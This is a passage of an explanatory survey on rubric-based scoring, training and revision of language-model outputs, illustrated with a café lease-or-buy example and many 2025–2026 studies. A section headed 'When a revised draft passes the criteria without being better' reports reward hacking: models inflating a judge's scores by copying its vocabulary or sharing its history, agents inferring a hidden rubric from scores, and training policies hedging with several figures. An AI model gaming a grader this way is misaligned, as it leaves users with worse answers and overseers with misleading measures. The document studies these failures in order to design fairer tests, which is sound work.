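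More rounds did not reliably solve the problem. Over four turns, some agents barely improved their drafts or made them worse, and even the best ones kept disturbing other content and undoing earlier edits. Chen and colleagues tried extensive prompt changes and a separate agent for revising, but the failures persisted. A list of what to keep, like the one in the café loop, is still worth sending but isn't enough protection. Regrading every criterion and saving the earlier draft are safer. The agents date from 2025, so newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes.

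### Gains on separate criteria

RefineBench grades the final answer on the same items it gives as feedback. A writer can improve on those items without improving in any other way, so tests that score the result on separate criteria measure quality better.

In the Writer-R1 project, Zhao and colleagues had six large models answer writing requests directly, revise with general comments from a language model, or revise with feedback based on a rubric. A separate grading model scored the texts on WritingBench, which has its own criteria for each request. All six models scored higher with rubric feedback than with direct answers. The table shows results for three of them, on a scale from 0 to 1. RubricGen-4B is a small model that the team trained to write rubrics.

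| Writer | Direct answer | Revised with human-curated rubrics | Revised with RubricGen-4B's rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.745 | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.795 | 0.824 | 0.846 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.796 | 0.838 | 0.864 |

The gains with RubricGen-4B are 5 to 7 points out of 100. They can't be compared directly with gains in a strict pass rate, but they are respectable for texts that were already good. The source of the rubric mattered less than one might expect. The team tried seven sources, including people and five larger models, with each of these writers, and revisions based on even the least useful source beat the direct answer every time.

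Some of the gain may come from extra attempts, since the revising models could write up to five drafts and the direct answer was a single draft. A comparison with revision based on general comments would help show how much, but the paper presents that comparison only in charts, without scores.

*Learning to Evaluate Before Improving* describes a similar method for AI agents that do scientific research. The system, AutoSciRub, writes a rubric before the research starts. It breaks a vague instruction into separate scientific goals, consults relevant literature and the available data, and turns the goals into criteria that a grader can check. The agent can see the rubric while it works, then uses it to find unmet criteria and revise the report and its supporting files.

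The main test was *ResearchClawBench* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 40 tasks from ten sciences. Each task comes from a published paper and has a rubric prepared by experts, separate from the one AutoSciRub writes. *Learning to Evaluate Before Improving* reports an average gain of 2.08 points across three language models in the same agent software, and 2.95 points across three kinds of agent software that all ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer model than any in RefineBench. On 20 tasks from another benchmark, AstaBench, the average gain was 16.8 points.

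The gains differ so much that the benefit must depend on the task and how it is scored. The figures also combine the effect of revision with the effect of using the rubric to guide the experiments beforehand. For an agent, this early guidance could well matter more than revision, because a missing experiment is harder to add at the end than a missing paragraph.

### Human writers

In the iRULER study, 48 people revised short argumentative essays that started at about 60 points out of 100. Bai and colleagues divided the participants into three equal groups. The first group received an overall score with general comments. The second saw a rubric with a score for each criterion but no explanations. The third used the full iRULER tool, with explanations and suggested edits. Writers in the first two groups could ask a chatbot for suggestions.

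The team graded the essays both with and without the rubric. Each participant also revised two essays without AI, one before the experiment and one after. The last column shows how much more they improved the second essay than the first, as graded with the rubric.

| Feedback | Gain, graded with the rubric | Gain, graded without it | Extra gain when revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| General comments | 16.2 | 16.1 | 4.2 |
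| Rubric with scores only | 23.8 | 19.2 | 6.3 |
| Rubric with explanations and edits | 30.8 | 26.7 | 9.7 |

Grading with the rubric favours the groups that had seen it. When grading was done without the rubric, the scored rubric raised scores by only 3 points more than general comments did, and the explanations and edits added another 7.5. The difference between the two rubric groups was statistically significant on this measure but not when the team graded with the rubric.

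These writers seem to have needed more than a bare list of criteria, which gave Gemini most of its gains. But Gemini's list was specific to each problem and sometimes contained the answer. The essay rubric covered general qualities such as organisation and vocabulary, so a writer could learn that an essay had a middling score for vocabulary without learning which words to change. One participant complained that it offered only general remarks, such as that the organisation was loose.

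Some of the third group's gain may come from the language model's writing, since participants could accept its edits with a click. A few found that the suggestions made their texts longer without adding much. Nobody had help with the final essay, shown in the last column. The third group still improved most on it, which suggests that the explanations and examples taught them something about revising. They revised the final essay in the same session, so the study doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

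### The dispute over self-correction

Before these experiments, researchers already disagreed about whether models can improve their own answers. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had a model comment on its own answer and then revise it, and reported better results on various tasks. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested reasoning problems, including school mathematics. Lee and colleagues summarise that paper as finding that revision often failed to bring consistent gains without good external feedback.

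Revision requires both finding faults and repairing them, and the later results suggest that the two sides were partly talking about different abilities. Gemini and Llama could repair many faults once they had the criteria, but they rarely found the faults when the prompt only asked for improvement, as Huang and colleagues would have predicted. RefineBench extends that finding from mathematics to essays and other open-ended work, with law as a partial exception.

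Obvious faults are easier to find. In the revision test by Yoshida and colleagues, models without a rubric achieved nearly four-fifths of the best gain, but the test began with deliberately poor documents. Such drafts have many faults to fix and little that revision could make worse, so p in the formula is low and even clumsy revision helps. The problems in RefineBench were hard, and a model that got one wrong had usually already given the best answer it could.

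A model may also find more faults if it has a better procedure for finding them. In STICK, the revision method based on Cook and colleagues' TICK checklists, the model works only from its own checklist and verdicts. STICK raised scores by 7.8 points on the reasoning questions in LiveBench, a benchmark with known correct answers. A model can't earn points there just by satisfying its own checklist, so the gain is good evidence against the blanket claim that models cannot correct their reasoning.

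The same checklists also helped when the model, instead of rewriting an answer, wrote several and kept the one that did best on its checklist. This raised scores by 6.3 points on WildBench, a set of real users' requests. The two gains come from different benchmarks, so they don't show whether revising or choosing works better, but choosing has the advantage that it can't damage an answer.

The unaided condition in RefineBench gave models much less guidance than STICK does. Its prompt didn't ask them to list requirements or check them one at a time, and Lee and colleagues accept that other prompts might produce different results. The models' near-zero gains are therefore best read as the effect of a bare request to improve. A useful next experiment would be to have Gemini write its own checklist for each problem and measure how much of the 44.5-point gain it achieves without the official one.

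It probably couldn't achieve all of it. For the café question, a model could work out from the request that a good answer compares the two costs and recommends an option. Writing those points down might remind it to redo the sum. But if the owner wanted no more than 200 words and never said so, the model couldn't discover the limit by reflecting, and somebody would have to put it in the rubric.

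## When a revised draft passes the criteria without being better

A writer who knows the criteria can satisfy the grader without helping the reader. Suppose a café draft fails C3 because it never mentions upkeep, so the writer calls the lease "all-in". If the grader accepts this, C3 is recorded as met and the writer is told to keep the phrase, even though the owner may still not know who pays for repairs.

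*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) argues that any method that favours high-scoring text can exploit a scoring error, whether it trains the model, selects among its outputs or rewrites its instructions. Suppose one draft in 100 contains a phrase that wins an undeserved top score. A system that keeps the best of five independent drafts will return one of these at most 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9% of the time. Revision can produce such a draft in fewer attempts, because each draft builds on the last and the feedback shows the writer what raises the score.

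*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a working system in which one model rewrote another's instructions to raise a judge's scores. One rewrite copied the judge's preferred vocabulary. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects didn't change.

### College essays with one model in both roles

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) showed the effect with human graders. They started with 23 personal essays people had written for college applications. One model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, scored each essay and suggested changes as the judge, then rewrote the essay as the author. Both roles used a rubric with four items (conventions, depth, details and style), each scored from 1 to 10, plus an overall score. Each essay went through five rounds.

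Each version had three human graders using the same rubric, and no one graded more than one version from the same run. With GPT-3.5, the judge and the people gave the original essays similar overall scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human ones and stayed high in the last round, when the human scores fell. Both sets of scores kept rising only on the conventions item, which covers grammar and punctuation. On the other items, the human scores levelled off after one round or dropped in the last few.

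In a sample run, the text is a student's account of learning to lead a school choral speaking team. The judge asked for deeper reflection, so the author added two sentences about building trust and inspiring others, and the judge raised the depth score from 7 to 9. In the next round the author returned the same text, but the judge lowered the depth score to 8 and the details score from 9 to 7, so some of the change in these scores is noise.

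The gap depended on how many earlier rounds each role was given. Pan and colleagues gave each role either one or three. The gap was clear when both roles got the same number, and larger with three rounds than with one. When they got different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant. Another GPT-3.5 judge, given one essay at a time and no history, produced scores close to the human ones. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. GPT-4 also overrated its revisions, but by less, and the human scores were rising by the end.

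With only 23 essays, the study could easily have missed a smaller gap. The judge without a history also never guided a revision, so the experiment doesn't show that its feedback would have produced better essays. The results still add to the case for a new grading session each round.

### Later tests with an outside measure

Newer models also raise a judge's scores over several rounds, but experts may not see the same improvement. In *Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol drafted patent applications and revised them over four rounds. When the model received a judge's reports, its average score rose from 5.43 to 6.71 out of 10 at a low reasoning setting and from 6.26 to 7.18 at a high one. When it was only asked to improve the drafts, the scores reached 6.33 and 6.73, so at least half of each gain needed no feedback.

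A patent attorney scored 22 drafts on the same five qualities. The judge's scores correlated well with the attorney's for figures (0.83) and fairly well for technical disclosure (0.62), but hardly at all for the strength of the claims (0.10) or resilience to examination (0.04). The low correlation for claims may overstate the disagreement, because the two sets of scores differed by only 0.32 points on average and the drafts may have been too similar to rank. Koike-Akino and colleagues warn against assuming that a gain in the judge's score means a gain in the attorney's.

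Scores can also rise because of presentation. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) raised AI reviewers' scores for research papers by an average of 1.21 points out of 10 without changing the methods, data or results. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) had one model review and edit 984 papers over ten rounds, and the overall score rose for 36% of them. Some of those edits may have made the papers clearer, so a higher score isn't proof of gaming.

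Revision can make text worse even when nobody is trying to raise a score. Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, had a model convert pictures of tables into web code and revise the code seven times using a judge's comments. A program compared each version with the correct table. Average accuracy fell from 0.792 to 0.772 on 476 financial tables and hardly changed on 272 tables from other documents.

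The best version of each financial table was on average 0.019 better than the first, but the judge couldn't reliably identify it. In a smaller comparison, accuracy fell just as much when the model received only a request to improve, without comments, so the damage seems to have come from unrestricted rewriting. Telling the model to preserve the table's structure reduced the number of severe losses.

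Revision works much better when the criteria closely match what makes the output succeed. In *RubricRefine*, LeVine, Evers and colleagues (2026) tested programs that combine several software tools. A model wrote a rubric from the task and the tools' documentation, then graded and repaired the program before running it. A program counted as successful only if it produced the correct result. The table gives the average success rate across seven models.

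| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 62% |
| Revision with free-form comments | 64% |
| Best of five, chosen with a task-specific rubric | 69% |
| Revision with a general rubric | 78% |
| Revision with a task-specific rubric | 86% |

These gains can't come from programs that only look good to the grader, because the programs are scored by running them. When GPT-4.1 wrote the programs, replacing it as grader with a Claude model made little difference (86.1% against 85.2%). But the method did worse than its competitors when the documentation gave the wrong names for the tools' inputs, because the rubric repeated those errors and the model writing the programs followed the rubric.

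*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) also found that feedback led to real improvement. To limit how much of the rubric could leak to the writer, the judge read the rubric and chose only one to three general improvement codes, then wrote its comments from those codes without seeing the rubric. One revision raised the average score from a separate grader in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points.

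### Learning a hidden rubric from its scores

Hiding the rubric doesn't stop a writer from optimizing for it. In *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, Girit, Shor and colleagues (2026) at Fulcrum Research asked AI agents to learn the preferences of a judge whose rubric they couldn't see. Each agent writes instructions for composing poems, and a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, follows them. Claude Opus 4.6 scores each poem against the rubric, and the agent receives the score. Each score uses up one unit of a fixed budget. At the end, the agent submits its best instructions, and the same judge scores the poems they produce on new topics.

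The judges differ in how generously they score, so the team puts the results on a common scale:

normalised score = (agent's score − score with no guidance) / (score with the rubric visible − score with no guidance)

A result of 0 means the agent did no better than a writer with no guidance, and 1 means it matched a writer who could read the rubric. A result above 1 is possible because seeing the rubric doesn't guarantee the best instructions.

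Across five rubrics, agents generally did better with larger budgets. Claude Fable 5 led at the smaller budgets but didn't improve at the largest, where it scored about the same as Opus 4.6.

One Fable 5 run shows how an agent can work out a rubric from scores. The judge favoured poems in the manner of Milton, and the agent used 478 of the 1,000 scores it was allowed. Poems written under instructions to write as a skilled poet averaged 3.3. Free verse scored 3.0 and high Romantic verse 4.1, so the agent moved towards the older style. It then compared high- and low-scoring poems, added features that seemed to help, and tested which ones mattered. By the end, most of its batches averaged more than 6. The final instructions scored 6.19 on new topics, closing 91% of the gap to a writer who could see the rubric.

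A café writer could likewise add the €2,400, see the score rise by 5 points, and learn both a criterion and its weight.

The final test used new topics but the same judge and rubric. It shows that the agent had learned a general way to score well with this judge, but not whether other readers would like the poems better. The experiment also suggests that if some criteria are held back to check a revision, their scores must not be used to guide revisions, or the writer may learn to satisfy those criteria too.

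### How to test a revised draft

When a revision is scored on the same criteria the writer received as feedback, as in RefineBench, a high score shows that the writer followed instructions but not that the whole answer is better. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026) has the same limitation because it uses one rubric both to generate feedback on a report and to score the next version. Its feedback is about the research process, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

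A fairer test needs some preparation before the first draft:

1. Write more criteria than the loop needs and set half aside at random as held-out criteria. Keep near-duplicates in the same half.
2. Run the loop with the visible half only, and save every draft.
3. Have a different model grade the first and final drafts on both halves, in a new session.
4. Count the criteria that went from met to unmet.
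5. Ask readers who haven't seen the rubric which draft is better, without telling them which came first.
6. Spend the same amount of computation on independent drafts, choose the best one with the visible criteria, and compare it with the revised draft on the held-out criteria and with blind readers.

Held-out criteria and blind comparison can reveal damage that the visible score doesn't show. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives an example from training. Models trained to give medical advice gained 5 points for coverage but lost 28 on a held-out score for appropriateness. Two judges who saw no rubric preferred the untrained model, one in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all. A judge from the same model family as the training grader found a smaller loss, which is a good reason to use a different family in step 3.

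Even a different grader may share the same mistakes. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models on their own judgments of mathematical answers. A panel from three model families still accepted 55% of the resulting errors, even though it passed an answer only if all three agreed. Checking a fact or calculation directly, where possible, is better than getting another opinion.

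For step 4, Chen and colleagues define a break rate:

break rate = criteria whose score fell / criteria that the earlier draft at least partly met

The denominator leaves out criteria that the earlier draft failed completely, since a revision can't make those worse.

Step 6 shows whether the feedback was worth the tokens it used. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) counts every token a method generates, including its critiques. Three rounds of self-criticism and rewriting take seven model calls, which could have been used for several fresh attempts. On mathematics questions, a 7-billion-parameter model did 3.6 to 10.1 points worse when it reconsidered its answers than when it used the same number of tokens to generate new ones and took the most common result. Reports and letters have no most common answer, so a grader has to choose among the drafts, and the grader's tokens must be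 counted too.

Studies differ on whether revising an answer works better than not revising it. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that nine rounds of revision with a judge's critiques did no better than the stronger of two alternatives, choosing from ten samples or taking a single ordinary answer. LeVine and colleagues, who used newer models and much more specific feedback, found a large advantage for revision.

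Suppose the café rubric has 20 yes/no criteria, and its author sets ten aside. The loop produces five drafts, and a separate grader checks the first and the last.

| | First draft | Fifth draft | Newly met | Newly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible criteria | 5/10 | 9/10 | 4 | 0 |
| Held-out criteria | 5/10 | 5/10 | 2 | 2 |

The visible score rises by 40 points out of 100, and the held-out score doesn't change. The break rate is zero on the visible criteria and 2 of 5 (40%) on the held-out ones. Perhaps the new draft no longer opens with its recommendation and has dropped the warning that the lease runs for five years. The four visible repairs may still matter more to the owner than those two losses, so blind readers have to judge the whole answer.

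Ten held-out criteria are also too few to be conclusive. If the writer were as likely to repair a held-out failure as a visible one (4 in 5), the chance of repairing two or fewer out of five would be about 6%, assuming the repairs are independent. The writer probably did better on the criteria it had seen, but a modest general improvement is still possible. Repeating the test on 50 requests would give a much clearer answer.

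Now suppose the best of five independent drafts, produced using the same total compute, meets 7 of the visible criteria and 6 of the held-out ones. The revised draft meets two more of the visible criteria but one fewer of the held-out ones. Someone who looked only at the visible scores would choose the revised draft without knowing that it did worse on the held-out criteria.

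## Choosing and testing criteria for scoring, training and revision

GRPO learns nothing from a criterion that every answer fails, but the criterion can still be very useful in revision because a model can often meet it when given it as an instruction. *RuACT* had Qwen3-4B answer medical questions eight times each and selected 100 criteria that none of the eight answers met. When the model answered again, it met these criteria 1.13% of the time without the criterion in the prompt and 91.25% of the time with it.

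According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, the criteria in any rubric are explicit, organised, separate from one another and verifiable. Scoring, training and revision each have further requirements of their own.

| Property | Scoring | Training | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graders agree on the verdict | Essential | Important, above all for passes | Helpful |
| Weights reflect importance | Essential | A starting point that may change | Needed only for priorities and stopping |
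| The standard stays the same | For all outputs compared | Within each group of answers | For all drafts compared |
| Current outputs differ on it | Useful | Essential | Unnecessary |
| It is hard to meet by a trick | Important | Essential | Important |
| It is cheap to grade | Useful | Essential | Less important |
| It locates a fault and implies a repair | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Essential |

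Scoring needs a more consistent rubric than training or revision does. A developer who compares two models has to use the same criteria, weights and grader for both. In training, GRPO compares answers only within a group, so the rubric can change between steps without making those comparisons unfair. In a revision loop, the rubric's author can add a criterion halfway through, as long as the grader rechecks the earlier drafts before the system picks the best one.

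*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) uses this freedom to change the weights during training. After each stage, it gives more weight to groups of criteria that the policy fails more often than average, and less to the others. Limits on these changes prevent a "nice-to-have" from outweighing a "must-have". The new weights show what the policy still needs to practise, so they would be a poor basis for a final score. In revision, the writer should fix both C1 and C4, even though C1 has 5 points and C4 has 2. The weights matter only if there isn't room for everything or the loop stops at a threshold.

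Criteria that every current answer meets also need different treatment. A scorer may want to keep one as a minimum standard, and a reviser needs to know what to preserve. For training, *RuACT* splits off narrower criteria that share the original's weight. If every café draft gave the €2,400, C1 could keep 2.5 of its 5 points, and new criteria for the total cost of buying and the total cost of leasing could get 1.25 each. When no answer meets a criterion, *RuACT* adds it to the prompt of a copy of the model and trains the policy to imitate that copy without the criterion in its own prompt. With both methods, Qwen3-4B averaged 59.1 on four benchmarks, compared with 56.5 with ordinary GRPO.

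Training on 5,000 requests with 16 answers each and 10 criteria requires 800,000 verdicts. A revision loop that grades three drafts on 10 criteria requires only 30, so it can use a much better grader even if each verdict costs more.

### Rewriting C1

| Use | Wording |
|---|---|
| Scoring | Says that buying is €2,400 cheaper over five years |
| Training | The same, with a separate penalty for giving a conflicting figure |
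| Revision | States a five-year cost difference that follows from the prices in the request |

The scoring version is easy to grade because it contains the answer. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas et al., 2026) recommends including the answer in factual criteria so that the grader can check it instead of recalling it.

It also suits training, because the policy isn't normally shown the criterion. But over thousands of attempts, a policy might learn to hedge with answers such as "Buying could save you €1,000, €2,400 or even €4,000." A separate criterion with a negative weight can penalise the extra figures without making C1 a compound criterion.

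When the scoring version is used for revision, the writer can paste in €2,400 without checking anything. If the criterion is instead "The cost difference follows from the prices in the request", the writer knows what to recompute, but the grader now has to do the calculation too. A careless grader might also pass a draft that gives no difference. Beginning the criterion with "States a five-year cost difference" prevents this.

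The revision version still works if the owner's figures change. At €240 a month, leasing would cost €14,400 over five years, €600 less than buying, and the scoring version would fail a correct draft.

The grader can have the correct answer while the writer gets only an instruction, such as to recompute both totals from the prices in the request. *Feedback Friction* (2025) makes this separation to test how well models use feedback. The model that writes the feedback receives the correct answer with instructions not to reveal it, and the system masks the answer if it appears in the feedback anyway.

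### When the writer can see the answer

Revealing the €2,400 doesn't harm the café owner if the figure is right and the writer corrects the rest of the draft to match. A writer who forgot upkeep might compare €12,000 with €17,400 and report a saving of €5,400. Replacing only the €5,400 would leave a sum that doesn't add up.

If the answer in the rubric is wrong, the writer will copy the mistake and the grader will approve it. In *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), AI agents reviewed 19 spreadsheet tasks whose rubrics the system had changed after comparing several models' attempts, and judged the reference solution wrong in 11. These tasks were unusual, so the general error rate is probably lower, but even an expert's answer needs checking before it goes into a criterion.

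Feedback that reveals the answer defeats the purpose when the goal is to teach the writer or test whether they can find it themselves. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) presents a rubric for feedback to students that scores usefulness and secrecy separately. Feedback that is highly likely to improve the answer gets 2 points for usefulness, even if it gives the answer away. Feedback that reveals nothing gets 2 points for secrecy, and feedback that supplies the exact missing piece gets 0. For example, "Add that buying is €2,400 cheaper" would get 2 for usefulness and 0 for secrecy.

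*Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026) excludes feedback that reveals answers, because copying those answers could hide the effect of the feedback's design. Including such feedback changed the significance of some comparisons but not the main result about which design helped learners revise most accurately.

### What a wrong verdict costs

If a strict grader overlooks one in five correct mentions of upkeep, a draft that meets C3 loses 0.6 points on average, and grading more drafts won't remove this bias. The bias can also rank the wrong model first if the grader mainly overlooks short phrases such as "upkeep included", because the more concise model then loses more points.

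In a revision loop, wrongly failing an output usually leads to only an extra round if the grader gives a reason that the writer can check. A wrong pass is worse because the fault stays. It therefore makes sense to tell a grader in a loop to fail doubtful cases and explain why, but the same instruction would bias the results when the grader is used for scoring.

Wrong passes also harm training more than wrong fails do. The policy learns nothing about upkeep if the grader fails every answer on C3, but it learns to write more vague answers if the grader passes them.

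### One rubric or several

Using the same rubrics for training and evaluation saves experts' time and trains a model towards the standard it will later be scored on. Mehta and colleagues at the data company Surge AI designed their criteria for both uses. Experts wrote 10 to 40 criteria for each of 1,000 training requests. After a 4-billion-parameter model was trained on them, the share of criteria it met on held-out requests rose by 15.5 percentage points. It also gained 8.4 points on AdvancedIF and 10.1 on MultiChallenge, two benchmarks from other teams. The gains on those two benchmarks are better evidence that the model improved, because a model tested on similar rubrics may only have learned what those experts tend to ask for.

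The criteria that Zhao and colleagues generated likewise helped in both training and revision, so a shared rubric can clearly work.

Schools have long had reasons to use separate rubrics for different purposes. Educational Testing Service's *Rubric for Rubrics* (2006), a guide to judging classroom rubrics, warns that rubrics for large-scale tests often have features that would be counterproductive in a classroom. They tend to give a quick overall picture, while a teacher often needs diagnostic detail. Training is another reason to keep a separate rubric for scoring, because reweighting and splitting criteria to help the policy learn makes old and new scores hard to compare. Once a writer or policy has worked towards a set of criteria, those criteria also no longer provide an independent check.

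The best compromise is probably to share the requirements across scoring, training and revision but let their wording and weights differ. For each requirement, the rubric's author can write a statement for the grader, including the answer if there is one, and an instruction for the writer. The training weight may change, but the scoring weight stays fixed. Held-out criteria stay out of both training and revision. In the café rubric, only C1 needs much rewriting, because criteria such as "Recommends one option" and "Is 200 words or fewer" already serve as both tests and instructions.

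### Before scoring: do graders agree?

To test a scoring criterion, its author can have several graders judge the same 30 or so outputs, some good and some bad, without seeing one another's verdicts. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) estimates how reliably graders can apply a criterion from how often they all agree. Three or more graders are better than two, because with two, unanimous agreement is the same as pairwise agreement and adds no information.

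For scales with several levels, Educational Testing Service considers it a plus if trained raters give exactly the same score 65% of the time and scores within one point of each other 98% of the time. On a yes/no criterion, 65% agreement would be poor, because two graders who each said "yes" at random 80% of the time would agree on 68% of outputs (0.8² + 0.2²).

Graders can also agree on the wrong verdict. To check for this, Mehta and colleagues have the author grade an answer by hand and compare the result with the grading model's. The author then edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the model's verdict changes too. One criterion said a poem should "avoid alliteration", and the model wrongly counted "his heart" as a violation. Defining alliteration as the repetition of initial stressed consonant sounds fixed the problem. For C1, the author could change €2,400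 to €1,400 in a good draft and check whether the grader's verdict changes.

### Before training: do the current answers differ?

For training, the developer needs to sample answers from the current policy and see how the verdicts vary. Eight answers per request are often too few. If the policy meets a criterion 10% of the time, there is a 43% chance that all eight answers will fail it (0.9⁸). With 32 answers, the chance that all of them fail is about 3%.

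Yazdani and colleagues compared pass rates from separate sets of eight answers. The correlation was 0.94 to 0.96 over all criteria, but only about 0.71 for criteria with pass rates between 10% and 90%, which are the most useful to GRPO. A developer who drops criteria after one small sample will probably lose some good ones.

A criterion can also produce a wide spread of verdicts without favoring better answers. *PReMISE* (2026) notes that length may separate many pairs of answers even though the longer one is preferred only about half the time. It therefore keeps a criterion only if the preferred answer scores higher on it in a large enough share of pairs. In *RubricCraft*, a rubric written from the task and the original workbook produced a gap of 10.2 points between the best and worst of three models, compared with 4.9 for the system's own rubrics. But it also passed 42.6% of wrong spreadsheets,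 while the system's rubrics passed 29.5%.

Training also needs a test of whether the grader gives credit to answers that don't meet a criterion. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that the training grader had judged correct and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met a particular criterion. GPT-4o mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases where it had before, and GPT-5.4 mini in 69.8%. In one of their examples, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure. The criterion requires the answer to ask where the patient lives, but the grader gives credit to an answer that only says guidelines vary by region.

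The wording of a criterion can be part of the problem. An answer that only mentions regional differences might pass a criterion that says to "consider" the patient's location, but not one that says to "ask for" it. *MetaRubric* proposes clearer wording during training and accepts a change only if it brings verdicts closer to reference judgments on held-out cases without changing the requirement. It also rates whether the answer meets the criterion, contains the required content and supports that content, then uses the lowest of the three ratings.

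On PubMedQA, a test of medical questions, the full method scored 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points higher than GRPO with a fixed grader. The method also includes a separate reward for answers from which a small model can extract the important facts, so the gain can't be attributed to the rewritten criteria alone.

### Before revision: does fixing the fault help?

A criterion is useful for revision only if meeting it makes the draft better. The most direct test is to take drafts that fail it, fix only that fault, and ask readers to compare the two versions without knowing which is which. If the fix makes no difference, there is about a 5% chance that readers will prefer the fixed version for at least 20 of 30 drafts.

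Yang and colleagues use a language model for a similar comparison in *Rubrics on Trial*. One proposed criterion required at least two reasoning steps before the answer to a multiple-choice question. Editing a good answer to break this rule removed its whole justification and made it worse, which seemed to support the criterion. But splitting another answer's one-step justification into two steps didn't improve that answer, so the system rejected the criterion. Repairing a failing draft is a better test than damaging a good one, since the damage may go beyond the criterion.

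People can make the comparison too. For *ProactBench* (2026), eight raters compared ordinary responses by Gemini 2.5 Pro with responses written with the rubric in view. Leaving out ties, they preferred the responses written with the rubric in 80% of 144 comparisons. This result supports the rubric as a whole but doesn't show which criteria helped.

Editing a draft to meet one criterion can also affect the verdicts on others. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) uses this effect to find duplicate criteria. If adding a sentence about upkeep to a café draft changes the verdicts on both C3 and "mentions maintenance", the two criteria probably overlap. If the addition also makes the draft fail C4, the writer needs to know to cut something when adding the sentence.

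The test should include the model that will do the revising. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models complete and correct feedback from programs that checked word counts, required words and similar constraints. After up to eight revisions, GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded on an average of 99.8% of tasks and Qwen3 1.7B on 17.4%. Model size was a poor predictor of success, since on tasks with an exact word count Llama 3.1 8B reached 79.4% and Qwen3 32B only 30.0%. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the length unchanged when asked to do anything from cutting 10 words to adding 20. Such a model might never get a 205-word café draft under the limit, however clear C4 is.

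Feedback that reads well may not lead to much improvement. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), a judge rated critiques from larger models more highly, but revisions based on them did not reliably improve more. *RealCritic* (2025) avoids this problem in mathematics by judging a critique only by whether the corrected solution is right.

### Measuring whole rubrics

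A list of criteria can miss the main purpose of a request even when each criterion passes its own test. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences, favouring difficult pairs, such as those where the worse answer was longer or better formatted. Annotators wrote 2 to 10 yes/no criteria for each request without seeing the answers. The table shows how often models chose the preferred answer.

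| Model | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

These models scored 22 to 28 points higher with human rubrics than with their own. Writing more rubrics or refining them repeatedly did not close the gap. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with just two randomly chosen human criteria per request, compared with 58.0% with a full rubric of its own.

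Five methods for generating rubrics recovered only 26% to 54% of the human annotators' criteria. Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched none of the human ones. Zhang and colleagues call this share the hallucination rate, but the name is too harsh because a criterion the annotators didn't think of may still be valid.

In one example, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favours an answer that assumes 3% over one that asks. Using the model's rubric would rank the wrong answer first in scoring, reward guessing in training, and lead an honest writer to invent an interest rate in revision.

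In Gunjal and colleagues' training experiment, model-written rubrics did at least as well as physicians' rubrics. This seems to contradict the results above, but that model had a good reference answer to work from, while the models in *RubricBench* had only the request. *RubricCraft* also suggests that a reference helps. Most of its advantage over the simpler rubric was present before any repairs, and the model that wrote its initial rubrics was shown how the reference solution changed the workbook.

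Comparing varied attempts can still expose gaps in a rubric. Hasanbeig and colleagues give the example of a request to add a column of totals to a spreadsheet. One attempt uses formulas, and another pastes in the same numbers, which won't update if the data change. Both pass a rubric that checks only the totals, but the difference between them suggests the missing criterion. The agents reviewed 19 repairs and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 neutral and 4 harmful. One kind of harm was accepting a mistake that all three models had made.

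Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, asked whether a rubric can be checked without grading any answers. They damaged 60 expert-written rubrics in eight ways, such as by merging criteria or making them easier to exploit. A statistical classifier using 17 measurements of each rubric identified the type of damage 75.0% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the rubrics and named the fault directly, was right 56.7% of the time and recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. The classifier had an advantage because it was given the change in each measurement from the undamaged original, which is not available to someone checking a single new rubric.

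Average relevance was a misleading measurement. Merging several criteria into one raised it, because each remaining criterion covered more of the task. An automatic system that maximises average relevance would therefore tend to produce compound criteria.

The team also checked the weights, using five simulated experts who voted on whether each criterion was essential:

essentialness = (votes for essential − half the panel) / half the panel

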